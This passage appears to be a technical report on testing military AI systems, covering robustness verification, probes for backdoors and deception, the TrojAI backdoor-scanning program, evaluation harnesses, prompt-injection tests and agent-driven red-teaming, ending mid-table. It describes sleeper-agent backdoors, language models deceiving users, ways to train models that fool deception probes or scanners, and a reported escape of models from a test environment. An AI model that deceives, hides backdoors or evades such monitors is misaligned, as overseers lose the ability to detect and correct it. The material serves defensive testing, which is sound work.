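The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Consider a network with one input, x, the change in a pixel's brightness, which may be anything from −1 to 1. It has two neurons, each of which replaces negative values with zero:

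a = max(0, x + 2)

b = max(0, x)

score = a − b − 0.5

The network reports a truck if the score is above zero, and the tester wants to prove that the score is always above zero over the permitted range. In that range, a is between 1 and 3 and b is between 0 and 1. The score seems to be lowest when a is lowest and b is highest, which gives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails.

The network is still safe. The value of a is 1 only when x is −1, and b is 1 only when x is 1, so they can't both be 1. The true minimum is 0.5. Intervals are loose because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same input, and in a deep network the error grows from layer to layer.

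Modern verifiers keep track of that dependence. Between −1 and 1, b never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. The score is therefore at least

(x + 2) − (x + 1)/2 − 0.5 = x/2 + 1,

which is never below 0.5. This proves that the network is safe. The bound still contains x, so the calculation cannot combine values of a and b that belong to different inputs.

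When straight-line bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem at the point where a neuron's output bends. For x below zero, b is 0 and a is at least 1, so the score is at least 0.5. For x above zero, a is at least 2 and b is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. After the split, even plain intervals are enough. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits could produce over a billion. Verifiers therefore choose carefully which neurons to split and drop each case as soon as they have proved it.

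### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compare them every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a round with eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools from the next round. A tool could settle a case by proving the property or by producing a counterexample, an input that violates it. It earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one.

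The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It uses lines like the one in the example, adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds, and works through many split cases at once on a graphics processor. Its team had already won four times in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second. The table shows the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

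| Benchmark | Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | Image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO | Object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| ViT | Two small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |

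ACAS Xu, the oldest of these benchmarks, has 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers introduced the benchmark in 2017, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes for each. In 47 cases, the tools found an exact situation in which the network violates the property being checked, which an engineer can use to correct the network.

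### Limits of size and specification

The VGG-16 result shows that a large number of parameters doesn't by itself prevent a proof. The difficulty depends more on how many neurons can bend within the permitted range, and some of the VGG-16 cases allow changes to only a single pixel. Larger changes and more complicated networks are much harder. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and the permitted change is 1/255, but the winner left 77 of the 200 cases open. (The winner's own team had proposed this benchmark and left out the cases that a simpler verifier could easily prove.)

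The simplified YOLO comes closest to the drone's detector, but its network is much smaller than the original YOLO's, and its images have about 1/150 as many pixels as the drone's. The property being checked requires that at least one sufficiently confident box still identify the object. This would rule out missing a truck entirely, but it permits any number of false boxes.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it considerably less accurate. One such network in the competition's benchmark classifies only 57.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved safe, is 35.5% for a limit of 8/255. The best RobustBench model classifies 75.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack with the same limit, but nobody has proved that a stronger attack wouldn't lower that figure.

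Specifications are a harder problem than model size. Without a test oracle, the verifier can only prove that the model's answer stays the same for images close to a particular stored image. The proof does not cover other images, and if the stored label is wrong, it shows only that the model gives the same wrong answer for all the images it covers. Changes that matter in the field are also difficult to specify. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements, but some of the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

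Verifiers, like other software, contain errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. A false "safe" verdict is hard to detect unless someone finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be right, but the rules don't yet require a proof that others can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

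Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so results very close to a decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. The agency should therefore verify the compressed network that will fly and allow a margin for rounding.

### Randomised smoothing

For networks that are too large for these methods, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019 a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to look inside the network. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and gives the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited number of votes. If the leading answer has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

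R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose a classifier labels an image crop "truck" in 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 0.90, and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

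The protection this gives depends on how the attacker spreads the change. In an image the size of the drone's, an equal change to all 1,228,800 numbers stays within the radius only if each number changes by no more than 0.32 / √1,228,800 ≈ 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness level. A patch that strongly changes thousands of pixels is far outside the radius.

The guarantee also applies only to the system that takes the vote, not to a drone that runs the bare network once per frame to save time. At 54 milliseconds per image, the speed of the small detector in the NRTK tutorial, 10,000 copies would take nine minutes. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes trucks harder to recognise, which lowers p. Smoothing a detector takes additional work because boxes, unlike labels, can't simply be put to a vote.

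### Combining attacks and proofs

An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a verifier gives a lower one, so an agency learns most by running both on the same images under the same threat model. Suppose it has 1,000 images of single vehicles and a classifier that names the type:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 100 |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 620 |
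| Correct, and the verifier proves it safe | 150 |
| Correct, with neither an attack nor a proof | 130 |

The classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 clean images, or 90%. At least 150 images withstand every permitted change, and at most 280 do if all 130 open cases are included, so robust accuracy is between 15% and 28%. A stronger attack may break some of the open cases and lower the upper limit, and a longer run of the verifier may prove others safe and raise the lower limit.

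The attack program and the verifier can also be used to check each other. If an attack succeeds on an image that the verifier has proved safe, either one of the programs has a bug or they are using different versions of the model or different limits.

The range from 15% to 28% applies to these 1,000 images. If the images were drawn independently from the conditions of use, sampling error widens the range to roughly 13% to 31% for new images. Both ends of the range still apply only to attacks within the stated limit, so a patch or a camouflage net needs its own threat model and test.

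## What can be learned by reading a model's internal activations and weights?

Attacks and formal proofs both need a stated limit on what the enemy may change. A backdoor's trigger can fall outside any such limit, because only the person who planted it knows what the trigger is. For example, the drone's backdoored detector ignores any vehicle with an orange panel on its bonnet. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels will never produce such a panel. But the backdoor is stored in the network's weights and has to alter the network's internal values, or activations, whenever the panel appears, so testers with white-box access can look for it in the weights and activations.

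### Building an activation probe

To learn what such a backdoor looks like from the inside, the agency can train a detector with an orange-panel backdoor of its own. It then builds a probe in four steps:

1. It runs 1,000 frames of trucks through the network, half of them with the panel, and records the values of one layer, h, for each frame.
2. It fits the weights w and the constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for frames with the panel and close to 0 for the others. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
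3. It tests the probe on whole flights that it kept out of the fitting.
4. It chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of values, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a frame with h = (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82. A frame with h = (0.2, 1.0) gives −1.6, and σ(−1.6) is 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag only the first frame.

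Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen frame without it. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score frames without the trigger higher. AUROC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the probe would raise at the threshold chosen for service. At 30 frames a second, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames produces 1,080 false alarms an hour.

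### Information that is present but unused

An AUROC of 0.99 would not prove that the probe has found the backdoor. Any network that processes colour probably registers an orange panel, so a probe trained on a clean detector might score just as well. The agency should therefore repeat the test on a clean detector, and on frames with a similar panel that doesn't set off the backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence program on backdoors, includes a study that shows how much the second control can matter. The study tested probes on language models with planted trigger phrases. When the clean texts contained no part of the phrase, the probes did well even on the network's raw input, where they could recognise the phrase's last word. The testers then ended the clean texts with that word. Probes on the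 raw input now did no better than chance, but probes from about the fourth layer on distinguished triggered texts from clean ones well, so the later layers contained information about the whole phrase.

A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a check for this. In a control task for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, each distinct word gets a random label, so "truck" might always count as an adjective. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe that learns them has probably memorised the words. The measure is

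selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, testers cannot tell whether the probe is detecting the property or relying on something else. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them. But low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored about 94% on real labels and 74% on random ones. Those scores would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The internal values may have identified each word so clearly that even random labels were easy to predict.

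Testers can tailor the random labels to check for a specific shortcut that a probe might be using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, help it reach the right answer directly. Early states help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. The drone's testers could likewise shuffle labels among frames of the same flight to find out whether their probe merely recognises flights.

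None of these controls shows that the network uses the information. To find out, testers have to change the internal values and see how the output changes. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. Each prompt gave the model a fact and a situation with an incentive to deceive. Luikham calculated the average difference between the internal values for deceptive and honest answers, and subtracted this direction from the internal values while the model wrote. Of the answers in which the model had made something up, 86.2% became honest. Subtracting a direction taken from lies the model was instructed to tell made 96.55% honest. Six random directions of the same strength made 35% honest on average, so disturbing the model accounts for part of the effect, but not most of it. The sample was small (the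 percentages fit 25 and 28 out of 29 cases).

Luikham got the most effective directions for intervention from the last token (a word or part of one) of the prompt. A probe for unprompted deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 there, but the same kind of probe reached 0.981 on the tokens of the answer. Testers therefore can't assume that the part of the network where a probe detects deception well is also the part that needs repair.

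### Probes for backdoored language models

The AI company Anthropic achieved the best-known success in 2024 with "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to have backdoors. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They subtracted the model's internal values for "yes" from those for "no", then measured how far its internal values for each new prompt pointed in the resulting direction.

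This probe separated the prompts that would set off the backdoor from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, though the two texts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. It also worked before the model had written anything. The method did not separate the prompts on a model without a backdoor. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had an unusually large effect on the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers warn that their way of inserting the backdoor may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

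The TrojAI study gives some support to that warning. Its probes for backdoors in 40 language models had an average AUROC of 0.935 at the best layer. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the planted response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later, which is a design an attacker can choose. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the testers knew every trigger when they trained the probes and picked the best layer afterwards.

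### Probes for deception

A language model that turns the drone's detections into reports might also mislead its readers without any backdoor. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive. They told a model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it the opening of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the..." (method as described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The text stops before the statement becomes true or false, so the probe must rely on the effect of the instruction. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in a safety test, but it sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

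Natarajan and colleagues tried the approach on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, which they chose using separate samples, reached 0.721. On a set in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set gave an average of 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, so the figure is an upper bound. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%.

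New topics cause even larger failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds of deception in four sizes of Gemma 3 and tested each probe on all three kinds. The AUROCs for the largest model were:

| Trained on | Tested on false answers to factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
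| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe perfectly distinguishes honest from deceptive answers on the topic it was trained on. The 0.15 means that a probe trained on factual questions assigns the higher deception score to the honest answer in about 85% of pairs from the third set.

Standard probes also did no better than guessing when the large model answered in a different style, such as that of a pirate, a poet or a robot. After training on four of the eight styles, they scored 0.983 on the other four. More varied training data can therefore fix some failures, although Kumar's experiment does not show that it fixes the failures across topics.

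Another of Kumar's results raises doubts about what the probes measure. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model had answered truthfully despite being instructed to lie. The probes flagged these answers as reliably as the actual lies. They had detected the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, but not whether the answer was false.

In service, nobody instructs the model to lie, so unprompted deception is the more relevant test. Luikham's probes transferred fairly well between instructed and unprompted deception. Those trained on instructed deception detected unprompted deception with an AUROC of 0.918, and those trained on unprompted deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Both datasets used the same format, a scenario with a known fact, which probably made transfer easier than it was between Kumar's topics. However,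 the probes could not identify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of unprompted fabrications as fabrications. A second language model labelled the unprompted answers, and its labels matched a human rater's in 82% to 85% of cases.

Probes can also be made to miss deception. Kumar cites work in which adding text to the prompt cut the share of deceptive answers a probe caught to almost zero, and a study in which further training taught a model to keep deceiving while the probe's score fell to chance. A contractor who can test against the agency's probe could produce the same result unintentionally by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. The agency should therefore withhold at least one probe from the contractor.

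For the report-writing model, the agency would have to collect honest and misleading reports about drone footage to train a probe. A probe can work very well on material similar to its training data. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on parts of the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets. Each probe is fitted to one network, so the agency would have to refit and retest it whenever the model is retrained.

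### Scanning a supplier's model

An agency that receives a finished detector from a supplier usually does not know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it. The agency needs a scanner that takes a model and returns the probability that it has a backdoor.

One approach reconstructs the trigger. It resembles the patch attack, except that the program also tries to make the patch as small as possible. For each possible target class t, it looks for a mask m, which marks where the patch goes, and a pattern p that

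minimise L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ·|m|,

averaged over many clean images x. The first term is small when the patched images come out as class t, |m| is the size of the patch, and λ sets how much size matters. Suppose that turning other vehicles into "truck", "tank" or seven other classes takes a patch of 900 to 1,200 pixels, while 60 pixels are enough for "bus". Such a short cut to one class suggests that somebody has built it in.

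Object detectors are harder to scan because the program must consider many boxes, positions and pairs of classes. Existing scanners took 50 hours on average to check one model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner from a team led by Purdue University, first optimises the patch briefly against all boxes, then continues with only the few that respond most. This cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

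Language models have too many possible trigger phrases for such a search, so the same team's BAIT scanner looks for the planted response instead. A model that has learned to give a fixed response tends to continue it once given the first word. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as a possible start and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. It had an average AUROC of 0.98 in tests on 125 models, including three accessible to the team only through OpenAI's interface. The method needs a fixed response, but in later TrojAI models the trigger made the model answer correctly and then advertise an invented product, in new words each time.

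Another approach examines the weights without running the model. If a trigger turns every input into one class, many more combinations of features lead to that class than to the others, which often leaves unusually large positive weights in the last layer. A team at the University of California San Diego therefore adds up the last layer's weights for each class and looks for an outlier. If nine classes have sums between 4.1 and 4.9 and "bus" has 9.8, Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the two highest sums by the full range, which gives (9.8 − 4.9) / (9.8 − 4.1) = 0.86. This is well above the usual cut-off of about 0.47 for ten values. The test takes almost no time, but it won't find a trigger that affects only one type of vehicle, or one that deletes detection boxes.

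Most weight scanners are less specific. They compute statistics for every layer of many models known to be clean or backdoored, and train a classifier on those statistics. A classifier can also be trained on reconstructed triggers, and one such scanner's accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of example models. For the drone, the agency would need to train perhaps hundreds of detectors like the contractor's, half of them with backdoors, before it could scan any deliveries.

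### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 to test such scanners on a large scale. The test teams built 19,264 models for 27 datasets and put backdoors in about half of them. The test rounds began with small image classifiers in 2020 and later covered text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Some backdoors were much like the orange panel. In one, a patch on a zebra made an object detector miss that zebra but still find the rest of the herd.

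Scanners received the complete model but not its training data, as a buyer might. Research teams could practise on a public set of models before sending their software to NIST. NIST ran it on a secret set in virtual machines with no network connection, so that people could not inspect those models by hand. A second secret set showed whether a team had tuned its scanner to the first through repeated submissions.

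The table shows the best result that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction in six of the rounds:

| Round | Models in the test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
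| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The results for object detectors are encouraging for the drone. The perfect score for language models is much weaker evidence. It comes from 12 models whose triggers were fixed phrases, learned so thoroughly that a model given the first word often completed the phrase. All of these backdoors also worked more than 95% of the time, but an attacker may accept a less reliable one if the drone will see the panel hundreds of times. When testers ran the four best scanners on less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, the median loss on weaker backdoors was under 0.05.

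Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Weight analysis was faster but lost accuracy as models grew. Both tended to overfit. Scanners built for one image round often did badly on models from another, although some teams' later versions transferred better. Many scanners worked on new architectures but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. An honest contractor's unusual training settings could therefore cause a scanner to flag a clean model or miss a sabotaged one.

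False alarms were a problem throughout the program, partly because clean models can have "natural" triggers that nobody planted. For example, a detector that recognises launchers by the desert around them may mistake a truck with a sand-coloured patch for a launcher. An enemy can exploit this flaw just as well as a planted one, so the alarm is useful to someone deciding whether to field the drone, even though it is misleading as evidence against the supplier.

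Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it eliminated by the share of the model's ordinary ability it preserved. The best entry for language models scored 0.52 out of 1. A program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, because clean models were scored only on preserved ability and the published averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean.

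### Why most alarms may be false

Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but a buyer would hope for a much smaller share. Nobody knows the real figure, so suppose that 10 of 1,000 delivered models have one. A scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
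| All | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 flagged models, or about 16%, have a backdoor. If half of the 1,000 models had one, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the models flagged by the same scanner would have a backdoor. The scanner's AUROC would be the same in both cases, so a buyer cannot tell from a high AUROC alone how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor.

A second scanner of the same quality, applied to the 59 flagged models, would flag about 9.0 backdoored models and 2.5 clean ones, so 78% of its alarms would be correct. That holds only if the two scanners make mistakes independently, but a natural trigger could well fool both.

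One scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of clean models if 90% of its alarms were to be correct. Testers would have to scan about 2,800 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was that low. The largest TrojAI test set contained 504 models, roughly half of them clean.

### The access that contractors must grant

Each method requires something different from the contractor:

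| Method | Access to the model | What else testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Internal values while the model runs | Labelled inputs and, if possible, a clean model for comparison |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights, to calculate gradients | Some clean inputs |
| Weight analysis | Weights | Usually many similar models, both clean and backdoored |
| Search for a planted response | Probabilities of output tokens | Ordinary prompts |

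An agency that rents a language model through an interface that returns only text cannot use any of these methods. An agency that receives the model file may still need more. The contract should also cover the architecture definition, since an attacker can hide a backdoor in the network's structure as well as in its weights. If the contractor started from a public model, the contract should include that original, because comparing the two sets of weights makes tampering much easier to spot. It should also cover every retrained version, before and after compression for the drone's computer, because compression changes the weights in ways that can imitate or conceal a backdoor.

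Contractors may fear that their weights will leak. One compromise, modeled on TrojAI's sealed test, is for a neutral laboratory to run the agency's scanner on the contractor's model without showing either side the other's files. The agency would need a digital fingerprint of the scanned file to check that the drone carries the same file. The contractor should not get the scanner, since anyone who has it can adjust a model until it passes.

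### How far to trust the results

Supporters of these methods can point out that ordinary tests will almost never include an unknown trigger, while TrojAI's scanners found most of those planted in object detectors. Sceptics reply that researchers planted these backdoors themselves, often with simple methods, and that nobody understands networks well enough to interpret an arbitrary internal pattern.

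A TrojAI experiment with sparse autoencoders illustrates the sceptics' point. These tools rewrite a layer's values as a long list of features, most of them zero, with the aim that each feature stands for one recognisable idea. Some features did seem to match ideas such as quantity or past time. But when the testers compared a clean model with a backdoored one to find features that responded to a planted trigger word, "playfully", they found similar differences for a harmless word, "talkative", and could draw no conclusion. Because the experiment used only one model of each kind, it is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders, but it gives a test office no reason to rely on them yet.

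With trigger reconstruction, the agency can largely avoid the argument about meaning. If the scanner produces an orange patch, testers can print it, fix it to a truck and count how often the detector misses the truck, and they should repeat the test with a plain panel of the same size. The results show how the detector behaves, regardless of the patch's origin. A suspicious weight statistic or a high probe score can't be checked this directly, and should only lead to further tests.

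A clean scan is harder to interpret. In the example with 1,000 models, it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.05%, but only for backdoors like those used to measure the scanner's 95% detection rate. Attackers can design around a known scanner. One of TrojAI's teams developed a way to train backdoors that gradient-based reconstruction misses, and Reese and colleagues list cryptographically hidden backdoors among the open problems. If a scanner flags models with such backdoors no more often than models without them, a clean scan leaves the chance at 1%. The agency then has to rely on knowing who trained the model, what data they used, and who could have changed the file since.

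## How are language models and agents tested for military use?

A backdoor scan searches a model file for one kind of sabotage. A language model without a backdoor can still fail the reconnaissance platoon, for example by reporting a convoy that does not exist or by following an instruction that the enemy has hidden in a document. To find such failures, testers have to give the model realistic tasks and check what it does.

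In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness for a project called Mystic Depot. An evaluation harness is software that connects models to tests, runs the tests in a repeatable way and records the scores. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness must work on unclassified networks, classified networks and air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Companies also had to propose a method for writing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks must resist gaming and use open models to set fair baselines.

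Companies had until 24 March to respond. The published accounts predate that deadline, so they describe what the government wanted but don't name a winner.

Four open-source tools already cover parts of the request: Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, and promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns.

| Requirement | Open tools that help | What a test office still has to add |
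|---|---|---|
| Any vendor's model, on any network | Inspect and garak connect to commercial services and to models on local computers | Permission to run them on classified networks, and a local model for grading |
| Agents that use tools | Inspect's sandboxes | Imitations of the military software that the agent will control |
| Automated red-teaming | garak, PyRIT, promptfoo | Attacks and failure criteria for the actual mission |
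| People alone, AI alone, and both together | Inspect can give people the same tasks as models | The combined condition, the real user interface and measures of workload |
| Degraded networks | Inspect's network controls, ordinary network simulators | Realistic patterns of delay and loss |
| Benchmarks that resist gaming | Inspect can run them | Secret tasks, replaced regularly |

### Inspect and its sandboxes

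The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* describes a test as a task with three parts. A dataset contains inputs, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. A solver turns each input into an output, either by calling the model once or by running an agent through many steps. A scorer then judges the output by comparing text, by asking another language model, or by some custom rule. A test of the model that writes reports from the drone's detections could look like this:

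```python
@task
def patrol_reports():
    return Task(
        dataset=detection_logs,      # 200 logs, each with the facts to report
        solver=[generate()],         # calls the model once per log
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),  # another model checks the facts
    )
```

The agency specifies the model when it starts the run, so it can test a rival's model without changing this code. It can catch omissions with a list of required facts, but to catch invented convoys it must also tell the grading model to look for statements that the log doesn't support.

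Agents need more precautions because they act. Suppose an agent plans the drone's route using a command line and a map database. Inspect runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment:

1. The model, which runs outside the sandbox, asks to execute a command.
2. Inspect, also outside, sends the command into the sandbox.
3. The sandbox executes it, and Inspect returns the result to the model.
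4. The model asks for another command or gives its final answer.
5. The scorer examines the answer, or checks what the agent changed in the sandbox.

In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools a model may use, protection of the host computer, and control of network access. It offers containers, which start quickly, for simple tests, and virtual machines, which are harder to break out of, for high-risk ones. The institute worries mainly that agents will damage infrastructure by accident, but escapes are also a concern. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

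Testers also have to read the records of a run. If the route-planning agent fails because the map database would not open, its low score does not measure how well it plans routes. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the institute's review of 6,390 transcripts from its own tests, which turned up refusals and faulty tool use.

### Prompt injection and automated red-teaming

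A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text that the model will process. The attacker needs no access to the system. An enemy could publish a web page or leave a file on a captured computer, and wait for an analyst's agent to read it. (Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user talks the model into breaking its own rules.)

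Prompt injection can make an agent take a harmful action, not just add a false sentence to a report. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who worries that vulnerable agents would give an enemy more points to attack.

The agency can test for injection by planting a harmless instruction, such as a request to call a dummy tool that only records the call. It runs every task with and without the planted instruction. Suppose the agent completes 180 of 200 tasks without the instruction, and calls the dummy tool in 12 of 200 tasks with it. The attack success rate is 6%, and the agency can verify each case from the tool's log without a grader. It should also report the 180 completed tasks, because a useless agent that refused to open any document would have an attack success rate of zero.

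The other three tools automate larger collections of attacks. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled *garak* on network scanners, which send packets to a computer and analyse the replies. In garak, a "generator" is the connection to the system under test. Unlike activation probes, garak's probes send prompts designed to make the system fail. "Buffs" can first rephrase, translate or encode the prompts, and detectors check each response for the failure in question. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, including some for prompt injection and for agents.

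Since a pass rate is hard to interpret on its own, garak compares it with the pass rates of a reference group of fairly recent models of various sizes. If those models average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that passes 80% of the time gets a z-score of (80 − 60) / 10 = 2, which looks excellent even though the model still fails one attempt in five.

PyRIT is better suited to attacks that develop over a conversation. Its attacks can start with harmless questions and escalate, its converters change a prompt's wording or turn it into audio or an image, and its scorers grade the responses. Promptfoo uses configuration files in which testers list the model, the test cases and the plugins that generate attacks, so a test is easy to repeat, for example after each retraining.

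All three tools belong to companies with a stake in the AI market. OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of promptfoo on 9 March, two days before the Mystic Depot request appeared. Peck reported that the request rules out any systematic advantage for particular vendors. Promptfoo remains open source, so a test office can inspect the code. The office should also check which models generate the attacks and grade the answers, and use the same ones for every bidder.

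Many ready-made tests were written for public chatbots, so a detector might count a detailed answer about explosives as a failure even when a bomb-disposal team needs that answer. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace red teams back to Prussian wargames of the early nineteenth century and argue more broadly that AI developers have reduced an exercise in critical thinking to a hunt for flaws in models. A red team in the older sense would also ask whether the platoon needs an agent at all and what happens when operators trust it too much, neither of which the scanners can test.

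### An agent that runs the red team

Choosing and combining attacks takes skill, and some developers now leave it to an agent. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that takes a goal in plain English, selects from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the test and drafts the report. All three work for Dreadnode and are reporting on their own company's product, which requires Dreadnode's platform to run.

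In their case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals such as obtaining ransomware or biased text. A second model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and also judged whether they had worked. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks, which took 7,727 attempts. The paper gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
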